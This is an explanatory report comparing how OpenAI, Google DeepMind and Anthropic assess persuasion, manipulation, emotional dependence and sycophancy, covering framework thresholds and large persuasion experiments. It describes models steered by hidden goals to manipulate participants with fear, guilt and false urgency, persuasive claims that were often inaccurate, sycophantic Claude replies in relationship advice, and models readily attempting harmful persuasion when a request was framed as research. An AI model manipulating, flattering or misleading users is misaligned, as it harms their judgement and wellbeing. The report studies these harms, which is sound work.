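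The old score was also flawed because being persuasive is not harmful in itself. Goldman and Kahn point out that researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories they believed. OpenAI's scale would have rated a model that was good at this as more dangerous.

### What the large experiments found

When OpenAI dropped the category, Krishna was right that the evidence was contested. Much larger studies came out over the following months.

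The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025). The researchers ran three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, in which 19 models argued about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared the ratings of people a model had tried to persuade with those of a control group. They also checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made.

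Bigger models and messages tailored to the individual, which people tend to worry about most, made fairly little difference. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27%. The best approach was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, or at least with claims that sounded like them. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers combined the most effective methods, the model shifted people's views by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points among those who initially disagreed. Around 30% of its factual claims were inaccurate.

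The effects also lasted longer than those in OpenAI's voice study. At least a third of the shift remained after a month, whereas only about a seventh of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a week. OpenAI's study measured party preferences and the other measured views on policy issues, so the gap may partly reflect how firmly people hold each kind of view. In the policy study, conversations were also 41–52% more persuasive than a short written message, which suggests that the single replies in the ChangeMyView test understated how persuasive a model could be.

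Changing how people feel about a candidate seems harder, at least in the United States. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had people talk to a chatbot that supported one side in a real election. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved about 10 points.

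All of these participants had agreed to take part in a study, but a real campaign first has to get people to talk to its chatbot. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this. In experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign adverts. Including the cost of finding an audience, the researchers estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48–74 with a chatbot, compared with $100 through traditional campaigning. But they judged traditional methods much easier to scale up, and concluded that chatbots did not yet pose a substantially greater threat.

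These results give some support to OpenAI's decision. No model came near the old Critical level of persuading almost anyone to act against their interests, so Mowshowitz's worst case is still a prediction. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that persuasion training could make a small, freely available model about as persuasive as GPT-4o. Anyone who wanted a propaganda machine could therefore build one even if a rule stopped OpenAI from releasing its own model. This is the best argument for treating persuasion as a problem for society as a whole.

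The experiments give much less support to the decision to stop measuring persuasion. They show that, before a model is released, researchers can use recruited volunteers to measure how far it shifts opinions. Researchers still cannot say how large a shift would be catastrophic, which is a good reason not to block a release based on the result but hardly justifies not publishing one. As with emotional dependence, a Research Category would have been a natural place for persuasion.

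The findings also expose a gap in the Model Spec, whose rule on political manipulation targets tailored messages. In the largest study, tailoring added little. Most of the added persuasive power came from training and from dense, often inaccurate information, which also works on a general audience. Rules about honesty may therefore matter more here than the rule on political manipulation.

Harmful manipulation does appear in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, and Google DeepMind (2025) added it to its own catastrophic-risk framework five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion.

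## How does Google DeepMind test for manipulation, and what follows if a model crosses its threshold?

In September 2025, Google DeepMind made manipulation a possible reason to hold back a model. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the new capability threshold for manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, and the company kept it when it revised the framework in April 2026. Google DeepMind has also run experiments with more than 10,000 people to try to measure how manipulative its Gemini models are.

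### What the threshold covers

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It sets each one by working out how a model could lead to severe harm and identifying the minimum capabilities the model would need. Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes one for manipulation. A model reaches this level if it can change people's beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in "identified high stakes contexts", and if this would reasonably result in additional expected harm "at severe scale".

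"Systematically" seems to exclude a model that persuades only an occasional person, and "substantially" seems to exclude one that has only a slight effect on many people. Google DeepMind does not put a number on either word. Behaviour has to change as well as belief, so a model that convinced people a dubious fund was safe would not meet the threshold if none of them invested in it.

The company decides which contexts count as high-stakes, and its published experiments cover public policy, finance and health. The threshold also requires that the change happen while people interact with the model. If a propagandist had Gemini write 10,000 fake posts, the people who read them would not be interacting with Gemini, so the threshold does not seem to apply.

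Harm is "additional" if it goes beyond what would happen without generative AI. "Expected" harm is how bad an outcome is multiplied by how likely it is, so a 1% chance of ruining 500,000 people counts the same as ruining 5,000 for certain. Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind gives no figure for severe harm, but it considers a wider range of harms. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) includes psychological harm and damage to democracy among the possible harms from manipulation, so a manipulated election might count even if nobody died or lost money.

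Google DeepMind classes manipulation as a misuse risk, meaning a risk that someone will use the model to do harm. It labels the threshold "exploratory" because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage, and it warns that the definition may change substantially. Manipulation is still subject to the same release rules as weapons and cyberattacks.

### What happens when a model gets close

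Google DeepMind tests each new frontier model before releasing it outside the company, and tests later versions if they are materially more capable. A model could improve a lot between rounds of testing, so the company sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level. If a model stays under the alert threshold, Google DeepMind assumes that no model it develops before the next round will reach the critical level.

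When a model reaches an alert threshold, experts assess how close it is to the critical level, and the company draws up a response plan. Most plans focus on adding safeguards. If the model still seems far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, the plan may include moving the alert threshold instead.

Crossing an alert threshold leads to more scrutiny but does not by itself stop a launch. In cybersecurity, for example, Gemini 3 Pro crossed the alert threshold by solving 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges. Google DeepMind then gave it 13 harder ones that simulated whole attacks, and it completed none of them from start to finish. The company concluded that the model was below the critical level, kept its cyber safeguards in place and released it.

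If a model reached the critical level for manipulation, Google DeepMind would have to develop safeguards and test whether people could get round them. It might train the model to refuse manipulative requests, monitor conversations, act against abusive accounts or verify users' identities. Staff would then estimate the remaining risk and write a safety case, which explains why the severe risk is now acceptable in a way that others can assess. The company could release the model only after an internal governance body accepted the safety case.

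The governance body can consider factors other than the safeguards. A small private release may pose less risk than a public one. A release may also add little risk if another company already offers an equally manipulative model with weaker protections. Comparing models this way is logical for a single release, but it could weaken the rule over time, since each lab could use the others' models to justify releasing its own. OpenAI attaches stricter conditions to its version of this exception.

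These conditions apply to releases outside Google. The company could still develop the model and use it internally, whereas OpenAI requires safeguards during development once a model reaches its Critical level. If a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google DeepMind "aims" to share information with governments.

### Why the threshold does not require tighter security

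Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run a copy without its safeguards. Google DeepMind therefore recommends a security level for each threshold, based on a scale from the research organisation RAND.

For manipulation, Google DeepMind recommends Level 2+, which adds protections against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. These protections include background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams and round-the-clock incident response. Version 3.1 raised the recommendation to this level for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. The company recommends Level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress and Level 4 for one that could fully automate AI research.

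Google DeepMind says it does not recommend tighter security for manipulation, because the harm would happen more slowly and society has workable defences against large-scale misuse. It also says tighter security would have "substantial costs to innovation".

The point about speed is reasonable while Google controls the model. If Gemini started talking people into bad investments, the company could retrain it or close the accounts responsible. But this kind of security is meant to prevent theft, and Google could do neither with a stolen copy. The slowness of the harm would then help only if someone else could respond in time.

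Google DeepMind does not name the social defences it means, but correcting false beliefs may be one. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots could increase Americans' belief in a conspiracy theory, and that later corrections reversed the effect. This is some evidence against Mowshowitz's worry that people resist giving up beliefs a model has persuaded them to hold. But the researchers supplied the corrections, and someone manipulated outside a study would first have to come across one.

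A better argument for moderate security is that a propagandist can train a small, freely available model instead of stealing Gemini.

### No lower level for manipulation

Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. In a note added in April 2026, Flynn and colleagues explain that these should help the company spot "less extreme risks sooner".

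Google DeepMind created one tracked level for weapons and one for misalignment. A model reaches the weapons level if its help to people with modest resources creates a material risk of an attack that does significant harm. It reaches the misalignment level if it understands its situation and evades basic oversight so well that the company cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. At either level, Google DeepMind has to assess the remaining risk and find it acceptable before releasing the model, but it does not need a safety case.

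Google DeepMind has no tracked level for manipulation or cybersecurity, though it says it may add more tracked levels as its analysis of threats develops. Manipulation still had none in October, when the company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assessed weapons and loss of control against both tracked and critical levels but manipulation only against the critical level.

The omission matters because Google DeepMind deems a model's risk acceptable under the framework if the model reaches neither kind of level. Suppose a model could reliably talk people out of their savings, and criminals were likely to use it to defraud 3,000 pensioners a year. If the company judged this harm significant but not severe, it would not need to do anything more under the framework. A weapons risk that the company judged equally significant would require a risk assessment and approval before release.

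The alert threshold does not solve this problem, because it is meant to warn that severe harm may be approaching. Google could still act under its other safety policies, which cover risks outside the framework.

### How the experiments worked

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind measures manipulation. The researchers ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people recruited through crowd-work platforms: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India.

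The researchers distinguish rational persuasion, which gives people facts and reasons they can weigh for themselves, from manipulation, which bypasses or weakens their ability to reason. For example, a doctor who explains a drug's side effects is persuading rationally, but one who frightens a patient into taking it is manipulating them.

The researchers randomly assigned about a third of the participants to each of three groups:

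- **Non-AI baseline:** People read a set of flip cards and did not talk to Gemini.
- **Non-explicit steering:** People talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. Its instructions did not mention manipulative tactics and told it not to deceive anyone or make up information.
- **Explicit steering:** People talked to Gemini, which had the same kind of hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.

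Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100, either read the cards or had at least five exchanges with Gemini, and then rated it again. The cards also favoured one side, so Gemini could not do better simply by being one-sided.

The researchers then gave people a chance to act on their opinions. In the policy studies, participants considered a national issue, such as whether India should replace farm subsidies with direct payments. They could sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus, or the local equivalent, to a campaign group.

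In the finance studies, people divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a riskier one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake a $1 bonus on their choice. In the health studies, participants chose between a stronger supplement with more risk of side effects and a milder one. They could ask to consult a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and they debriefed participants.

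### What changed people's minds

Akbulut and colleagues call the effect on people "efficacy" and measured it by comparing people who talked to Gemini with those who read the cards. Participants who were neutral or agreed with Gemini at the start could become more convinced, while those who disagreed could switch sides. They also counted how many people agreed to act, for example by signing the petition, and how many gave up money.

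The table shows where Gemini had a statistically clear advantage over the cards.

| Subject | More convinced | Switched sides | Agreed to act | Gave up money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Finance | Yes, especially with explicit steering | Yes | No | Yes |
| Health | No; it did worse than the cards with non-explicit steering | Only with explicit steering | No | No |

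Gemini was most effective in finance and least effective in health. The researchers suggest that its safety training on health may have made it stick too closely to its instructions, and participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable on that subject. The health cards it was compared against also worked unusually well, perhaps because they looked like reviews from a focus group, so Gemini's low score in health may partly reflect how persuasive the cards were.

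The baseline also limits what a high score means. The experiments show that Gemini can often outperform the baseline of six flip cards, but they did not compare it with a skilled salesperson or a campaign volunteer.

Results in India also differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. On health and public policy, Indian participants were more likely to agree to act or give up money, even though their beliefs were less likely to strengthen. A test in one country may therefore be a poor guide to the risk in another, and people's actions may be hard to predict from changes in their beliefs.

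The researchers also measured propensity, or how often a model tries to manipulate people, whether or not it succeeds. They used another language model to look for eight tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. Gemini's replies contained at least one of these tactics 30.3% of the time with explicit steering and 8.8% of the time with non-explicit steering.

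Gemini used manipulative tactics more than three times as often when told to, but in the policy studies this did not make it significantly more effective. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them where it maligned other groups or made them doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations. Gemini might, for example, have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting its arguments.

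These results are consistent with the large political experiments, in which much of the persuasive effect came from dense information. They also create a problem for a manipulation threshold, because efficacy, like OpenAI's old score, includes any change of mind, however the model achieved it. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" for this reason.

### What Google DeepMind reports about Gemini

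Google DeepMind used a smaller experiment, with 610 people in Britain, to assess Gemini 3 Pro for its release in November 2025. The company found that the model influenced people more than flashcards did on most measures, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. The results did not come near the alert threshold.

Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether or not the models were instructed to persuade. This had little effect on the rating, because Google DeepMind relies mainly on efficacy to judge whether a model is near the critical level. The company said it would keep monitoring the behaviour and explore further safeguards.

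Google DeepMind published the next result in February 2026, in its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). The model's highest odds ratio for a change in belief was 3.6, the same as Gemini 3 Pro's, and it did not reach the alert threshold.

An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome in two groups, so it does not by itself show how many people changed their minds. If 20% of people who read the cards switched sides, their odds of switching would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. An odds ratio of 3.6 would put the odds at 0.9 for people who talked to Gemini, meaning that about 47% of them switched. If only 5% of the card readers switched, the same ratio would mean about 16% with Gemini. The model card also gives no figure for the alert threshold, so readers cannot tell how close 3.6 is to it.

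Outside tests of Gemini 3 Pro produced mixed results on its willingness to help with harmful persuasion. Testers working with Google DeepMind used about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found a low overall rate of overtly harmful replies. But FAR.AI, a research group, found that the model almost never refused to attempt persuasion on clearly harmful topics. FAR.AI's paper *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro made such attempts 35% of the time, compared with less than 10% for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. At least one of FAR.AI's prompts presented the task as a research study, which may have made the models more willing to comply.

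FAR.AI's result is compatible with Google DeepMind's rating. The threshold concerns how well a model can manipulate people, whereas refusals are a safeguard, and the framework requires extra safeguards only after a model reaches the threshold. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, notes that Google DeepMind separately tests its safeguards on dangerous topics. A model can therefore stay below the manipulation threshold while agreeing to almost every harmful request in a test like FAR.AI's. That may be tolerable if catastrophe is the only concern, but it is much less tolerable for smaller harms.

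### From an odds ratio to severe harm

Suppose a fraudster gets a million people to talk to a model, and 20% of them would have believed the pitch if they had read it on cards. With an odds ratio of 3.6, the model would persuade about 270,000 more people than the cards would. If each of those additional people lost $1,000, the extra losses would total about $270 million. That would be an enormous fraud, but far below the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

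The number of people the fraudster reaches and the amount each person loses matter as much in this calculation as the odds ratio, but the experiments measure neither. They also cannot show whether people who accept a claim in a study would risk their savings on it.

Researchers cannot close this gap directly, because it would be unethical to seriously harm volunteers to find out whether a model could. Akbulut and colleagues instead look for small changes that might add up to serious harm across a society. They acknowledge that nobody in the experiments came to real-world harm and that conversations between one person and one model provide little evidence about the manipulation of whole groups.

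The experiments could overstate or understate the risk. Participants had little to lose and had agreed to take part, so they may have been easier to influence than people in everyday life. But each had only a short text conversation, while a real manipulator could use a familiar voice, learn about a person over several months or target someone in a crisis. King says Google DeepMind plans to study audio, video and models that can take actions, and is exploring how to run ethical tests involving deeply held personal beliefs.

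Tests for weapons have a similar weakness. Google DeepMind admits that its estimates of harm from weapons are highly uncertain, partly because there is little historical data. Cybersecurity has more data to draw on. The company studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years and asked experts what each stage would have cost the attackers. The Gemini 3 Pro report describes no comparable exercise for manipulation.

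If the highest odds ratio in its experiments rose from 3.6 to 10 in one generation of models, Google DeepMind would still have good reason to investigate. But experts would have to decide whether the new model could cause severe harm, and the company acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". They would have to infer less from the experiments to judge whether a model had reached a tracked level, because the losses that researchers can simulate are closer to significant harm than to a catastrophe.

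### Dependence without a manipulator

Google DeepMind defines manipulation risk as misuse, so its threshold does not cover harm that occurs without misuse, however many people it affects. For example, a person who talks to Gemini every evening and gradually stops seeing friends may be harmed even though nobody gave the model a hidden goal and the person may have asked for its company.

Manipulation and dependence can overlap. If a criminal used Gemini to run thousands of fake romances and ask the victims for money, the victims' dependence would be part of the manipulation. The threshold could then apply if the expected harm was severe enough, but it would not cover the same attachment if no criminal was involved.

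The experiments would probably also miss dependence. They measure whether people change their minds about a policy, fund or supplement after one conversation, while dependence builds up over many. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship, romance and mental health among possible subjects for future studies.

Their propensity measure could help with some of this work. A chatbot that says it will be hurt if the user logs off is appealing to guilt, and a test could count such messages without waiting for anyone to be harmed. But Google DeepMind focuses on outcomes in its framework, so a high rate of such messages would not by itself put a model at the threshold. The measure would also miss ordinary warmth, which can increase attachment without any manipulative tactic.

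Google could set a launch threshold for dependence without classifying it as manipulation. It already sets launch thresholds for child safety outside the framework, and Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro met them.

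## How does Anthropic handle harms that its scaling policy excludes?

Unlike Google DeepMind's framework, Anthropic's voluntary scaling policy has no threshold for manipulation. It also has none for emotional dependence. The company handles these harms by studying how people use Claude, changing how it trains the model, and setting rules for customers.

### What the scaling policy leaves out

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, covers only catastrophic risk, meaning the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Unlike OpenAI's definition, Anthropic's gives no number of deaths or dollars, so readers cannot estimate how many harmed users would amount to a catastrophe. The closest the policy comes to a figure is its threshold for new biological weapons, which concerns events at least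 as bad as COVID-19.

The policy has no separate threshold for manipulation of users, but mentions it under the thresholds for sabotage and automated research. Anthropic suggests that a developer could support an argument that its AI will not commit sabotage, or has no dangerous goals, with evidence that its models do not tend to deceive or manipulate users. This treats manipulation as a warning sign about the model, regardless of its effect on users.

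Anthropic says in its scaling policy that other risks are also important, but it handles them through its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. It excludes them for much the same reason as OpenAI, to keep the policy focused on the central measures against the risks it prioritises most. Anthropic's separate compliance framework does cover harmful manipulation.

Harms outside the scaling policy also do not get some of the scrutiny that catastrophic risks do. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on catastrophic risks every three to six months and submits them to outside reviewers. Employees can report breaches of the scaling policy through an anonymous channel. They can raise other concerns in a general forum, or through an emergency system if someone may be using Claude to do harm.

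However, the policy now guarantees less than it used to, even for the harms it covers. Anthropic once promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what its rivals did. Since February 2026, it has separated its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

### Five dimensions and no score

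Anthropic's Safeguards team writes and enforces the Usage Policy. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the team's Unified Harm Framework, which covers five dimensions of harm: physical, psychological, economic, societal and individual autonomy. The team also considers the likelihood and scale of misuse when it writes rules and decides how to enforce them. Anthropic calls the framework a "structured lens" rather than a formal grading system.

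As an illustration, imagine that a company builds a companion app on Claude. It writes a persona that sulks whenever a user mentions plans with friends, because lonely users keep their subscriptions. A reviewer could apply the five dimensions like this:

- **Psychological:** The user may become lonelier and more attached to the persona, and feel guilty about going out.
- **Individual autonomy:** The persona is steering a choice that belongs to the user, and the user may not notice.
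- **Physical:** There is probably no direct harm, but someone who has lost touch with friends may have nobody to call in a crisis.
- **Economic:** The user keeps paying for a subscription that they might otherwise cancel.
- **Societal:** One such app would hardly matter, but if millions of people used apps like it, friendships and community groups could suffer.

The reviewer would then consider how likely these harms are and how many people use the app. This is a sensible way to make sure that reviewers looking for physical danger don't overlook the effect on autonomy. But two reviewers could agree on every line above and still disagree about whether to ban the persona, warn the company or do nothing. The framework has no score, so Anthropic has not set a level of harm at which it must act.

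The persona is a case of misuse because a company designed it to exploit people. If Claude drifted into the same behaviour on its own, the five dimensions would apply to the harm equally well, but Anthropic would have to change the model because there would be no customer to discipline.

The Safeguards team can affect a launch even when the scaling policy sets no threshold for a harm. Before Anthropic released a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, its tests showed that spammers could use the tool to create and spread more spam. The company built new detection methods before the launch and gave itself a way to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts. Spam is not a catastrophic risk, and the scaling policy did not require the tests or these safeguards.

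### What people bring to Claude

Anthropic's research on societal impacts is supposed to show which harms need attention. Its *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) was an early attempt to measure emotional use of Claude. The researchers analysed about 4.5 million conversations with Clio, a tool that sorts and summarises chats automatically to protect users' privacy. They removed requests for stories and other content, as well as very short role-plays. That left 131,484 conversations, or 2.9%, in which people wanted things like advice, coaching, counselling or company. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

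Claude resisted what a user said or asked for in fewer than 10% of the supportive conversations, usually for safety reasons, such as when someone asked for dangerous weight-loss advice. The researchers scored the mood of people's messages from −1 to +1 and compared each person's first three messages with their last three. People tended to end slightly more positive than they began, and Anthropic found the absence of clear negative spirals reassuring.

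This is only mildly reassuring. Anthropic acknowledges that people often start by describing a problem, so their first messages may sound gloomier than later ones whatever Claude does. A person's mood might also improve because Claude agreed with everything they said.

The study could not measure emotional dependence because the researchers looked at single conversations and did not follow people over time. They also left out extreme use and the reinforcement of delusions. Anthropic said it wanted to discourage dependence and would use later studies to learn what extreme use looks like. It had begun working with ThroughLine, a specialist in online crisis support, and said the findings were already informing those consultations and some joint testing. It did not name any rule or release that had changed.

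### Conversations that may weaken a person's judgement

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked more directly for harm. Researchers from Anthropic and two outside research groups studied 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 to find out how often talking to Claude might lead people to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values.

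A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm. They looked for three kinds:

- **Reality distortion:** Claude might confirm a user's belief that colleagues and intelligence agencies are stalking them.
- **Value judgement distortion:** A user might let Claude decide whether their partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion:** A user might ask Claude what to text a date, send it word for word, and come back for the next line.

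One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on their potential for each kind of distortion. The most common severe rating was for reality distortion, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use.

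The researchers calculate that if the same low rate applied to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of those conversations would still have severe potential for reality distortion.

They also found signs that some harm had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted distorted beliefs, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators as a result. In 0.018%, users seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since someone who regrets a message has little reason to go back and tell Claude.

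The ratings are rough, however. Claude's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels. A model could match that rate while often rating mild cases as moderate, which would inflate any figure that combines moderate and severe cases.

Sharma and colleagues recorded emotional attachment to Claude and reliance on it as conditions that might make distortion more likely, not as harms in themselves. Someone who talks to Claude for five hours a night would therefore not count as disempowered if they saw clearly and acted on their own values. Distortion was more common where attachment or reliance was stronger. Among conversations with moderate or severe reliance, about a quarter involved people whose other sources of support had collapsed.

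### Why user ratings don't solve the problem

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause. The new models may have contributed, but the share rose over several months, and the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed.

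Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average, even when they appeared to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they did not know it was false. Ratings fell below average only when there were signs that users had acted or made judgements against their own values, which they often regretted.

This is a problem for any lab that trains on what users like. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a preference model, which scores replies during training so that the chatbot learns to produce the better ones. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to draw disempowering answers from Claude, generated 32 replies to each, and selected those the preference model scored highest. Selecting them did not change the rate of disempowering replies much, so on these prompts the usual training signal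 neither worsened the problem nor fixed it.

They recommend training models on people's long-term interests, interviewing users and developing new benchmarks. They do not report that Anthropic changed a policy, a test or a release because of the findings.

### What the constitution asks of Claude

Anthropic does have a written standard for how Claude should behave in such conversations. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026) describes the character and values that Anthropic tries to train into the model. Claude is meant to avoid flattery and encouraging excessive engagement or reliance that is not in a person's genuine interest.

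Reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may be happy never to learn how to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. Askell and Carlsmith want people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it improves their lives and not because they feel compelled to.

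They call manipulation and fostering isolation corrosive, but also count moralising and paternalism as disrespectful. The sulking persona would clearly fail this standard. Companies may give Claude a persona, but Claude should give them less benefit of the doubt as the potential for harm rises. A harder case is a user who is content with few friends and enjoys a nightly chat. Claude has to judge whether that person's reliance is a problem, often from one conversation.

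Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer judgement to fixed rules. They worry that teaching Claude to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations might also teach it to care more about protecting itself than about the person. They think rules make more sense when mistakes would have severe consequences. They accept that judgement is less predictable and harder to evaluate.

### A finding that changed the training

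Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) is the best example of research affecting a model. From a sample of 1 million conversations in March and April 2026, researchers identified about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader then checked for sycophancy, using criteria such as whether Claude was willing to disagree and kept its praise in proportion.

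Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In relationship conversations, it often agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. It also helped some users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

Anthropic decided to work on relationships first. Spirituality had the higher rate, but relationships produced more sycophantic conversations in total. The company then took these steps:

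1. Researchers looked for the cause. They found that users challenged Claude more often about relationships, and that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back, compared with 9% where they did not.
2. They turned the common ways of pushing back into invented relationship scenarios for training.
3. Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed the constitution.
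4. To test the new models, researchers gave them part of a real conversation in which an older model had been sycophantic, presented as if the new model had written the earlier replies. They then graded what it said next.

In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. It also improved on other subjects, as did another new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic says it cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because a lot changes between models. The test began with conversations that had already gone wrong, so it does not measure how often the new models are sycophantic in everyday use.

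Anthropic used this research to change how it trained its models and to compare them. The research did not set a condition for release, because Anthropic did not say what rate of sycophancy would have led it to hold either model back.

### Jobs

Anthropic treats job loss mainly as a subject for economic research. It launched the Economic Index in February 2025 and had published six reports by July 2026. For these reports, it analyses millions of anonymised conversations to learn how people use Claude for different tasks at work, and it publishes the underlying data. It also surveys users about how AI is changing their jobs.

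Records of Claude's use can show that accountants are giving it more of their work, but not whether their employers then hired fewer accountants. In 2025, Anthropic began offering grants of $10,000 to $50,000 to study such effects. In June 2026, it committed $200 million to a fund for larger trials and for research on promising public policies.

Anthropic does not link the Index to any test a model must pass or any change to a release. That is understandable, because a model that does an accountant's work well is doing what its developer intended. Retraining can make Claude less sycophantic, but it could prevent accountants from losing jobs to Claude only by making Claude less useful. The Index could still be a reason to release a model more slowly, but Anthropic has not said what result would justify that.

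### What outsiders can check

Anthropic's approach has an advantage for harms that do not fit a threshold. The company could try to improve relationship advice without first showing that bad advice could kill thousands of people. The approach also suits a trait like warmth, which Kirk and colleagues found does not simply become more dangerous as it increases. Anthropic can use a constitution to describe warmth that does not displace a user's relationships with other people, which would be very hard to express as a capability threshold.

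Outsiders cannot tell when Anthropic should have acted and did not. The company retrained Claude after finding sycophancy in 25% of relationship conversations, but it is unclear whether it would have done so at 15%. It is also unclear whether the rise in potentially harmful conversations in mid-2025 called for a response, because Anthropic had not said how large an increase would require one.

In October 2024, Anthropic published a list of its own lapses under its scaling policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. These were minor failings, but the company could identify the late tests because it had promised to test every three months. The harm framework sets no deadlines or limits, so nobody could write a similar list for it.

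Anthropic could make its work on these harms easier to check without treating them as catastrophic. Under the scaling policy, it already publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of nonbinding public goals, and promises to grade its progress toward them. It could set a similar goal for sycophancy or unhealthy reliance and report every new model's result on the same test. The public would then know if Anthropic missed the goal, though a miss would not have to block a release.

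Sharma and colleagues published their rating instructions, so other labs can apply them to their own chatbots. But the conversations in the study are private, so outside researchers can't tell whether the rise of 2025 has continued unless Anthropic repeats the study and publishes the result.

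## How do system cards test for emotional dependence and mental-health harm?

Since October 2025, OpenAI has published scores for emotional reliance and mental health with many of its new models. The scores measure how well a model follows OpenAI's rules in difficult conversations, but not how many users become dependent on it. OpenAI has also changed the tests several times, so scores for models released a few months apart can be hard to compare.

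### How a conversation becomes a score

OpenAI first writes a detailed guide, which it calls a taxonomy, to good and bad replies in each kind of sensitive conversation. Its guide to emotional reliance separates healthy use from signs that someone is attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. Its mental-health guide covers psychosis, mania and less severe signs such as an isolated delusion.

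In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. ChatGPT thanks the user, says it is there to add to what they get from people rather than replace it, and asks why these conversations feel easier. In another, a frightened user believes passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT takes the fear seriously but says plainly that no aircraft can do that, then suggests ways to calm down and people to contact.

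The original test had four steps:

1. Staff built a set of conversations around cases in which existing models had not given ideal replies. These were typically very long, and the earlier turns included bad replies from past models.
2. The model being tested wrote the next reply.
3. Another language model checked whether that reply contained anything OpenAI's policy disallows.
4. OpenAI reported the share of replies that passed, a score it called "not_unsafe".

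A score of 0.976 means that 24 of every 1,000 replies broke the policy. In its 2026 cards, OpenAI says it runs such tests without ChatGPT's other safeguards, so the scores measure the model alone, not the whole product.

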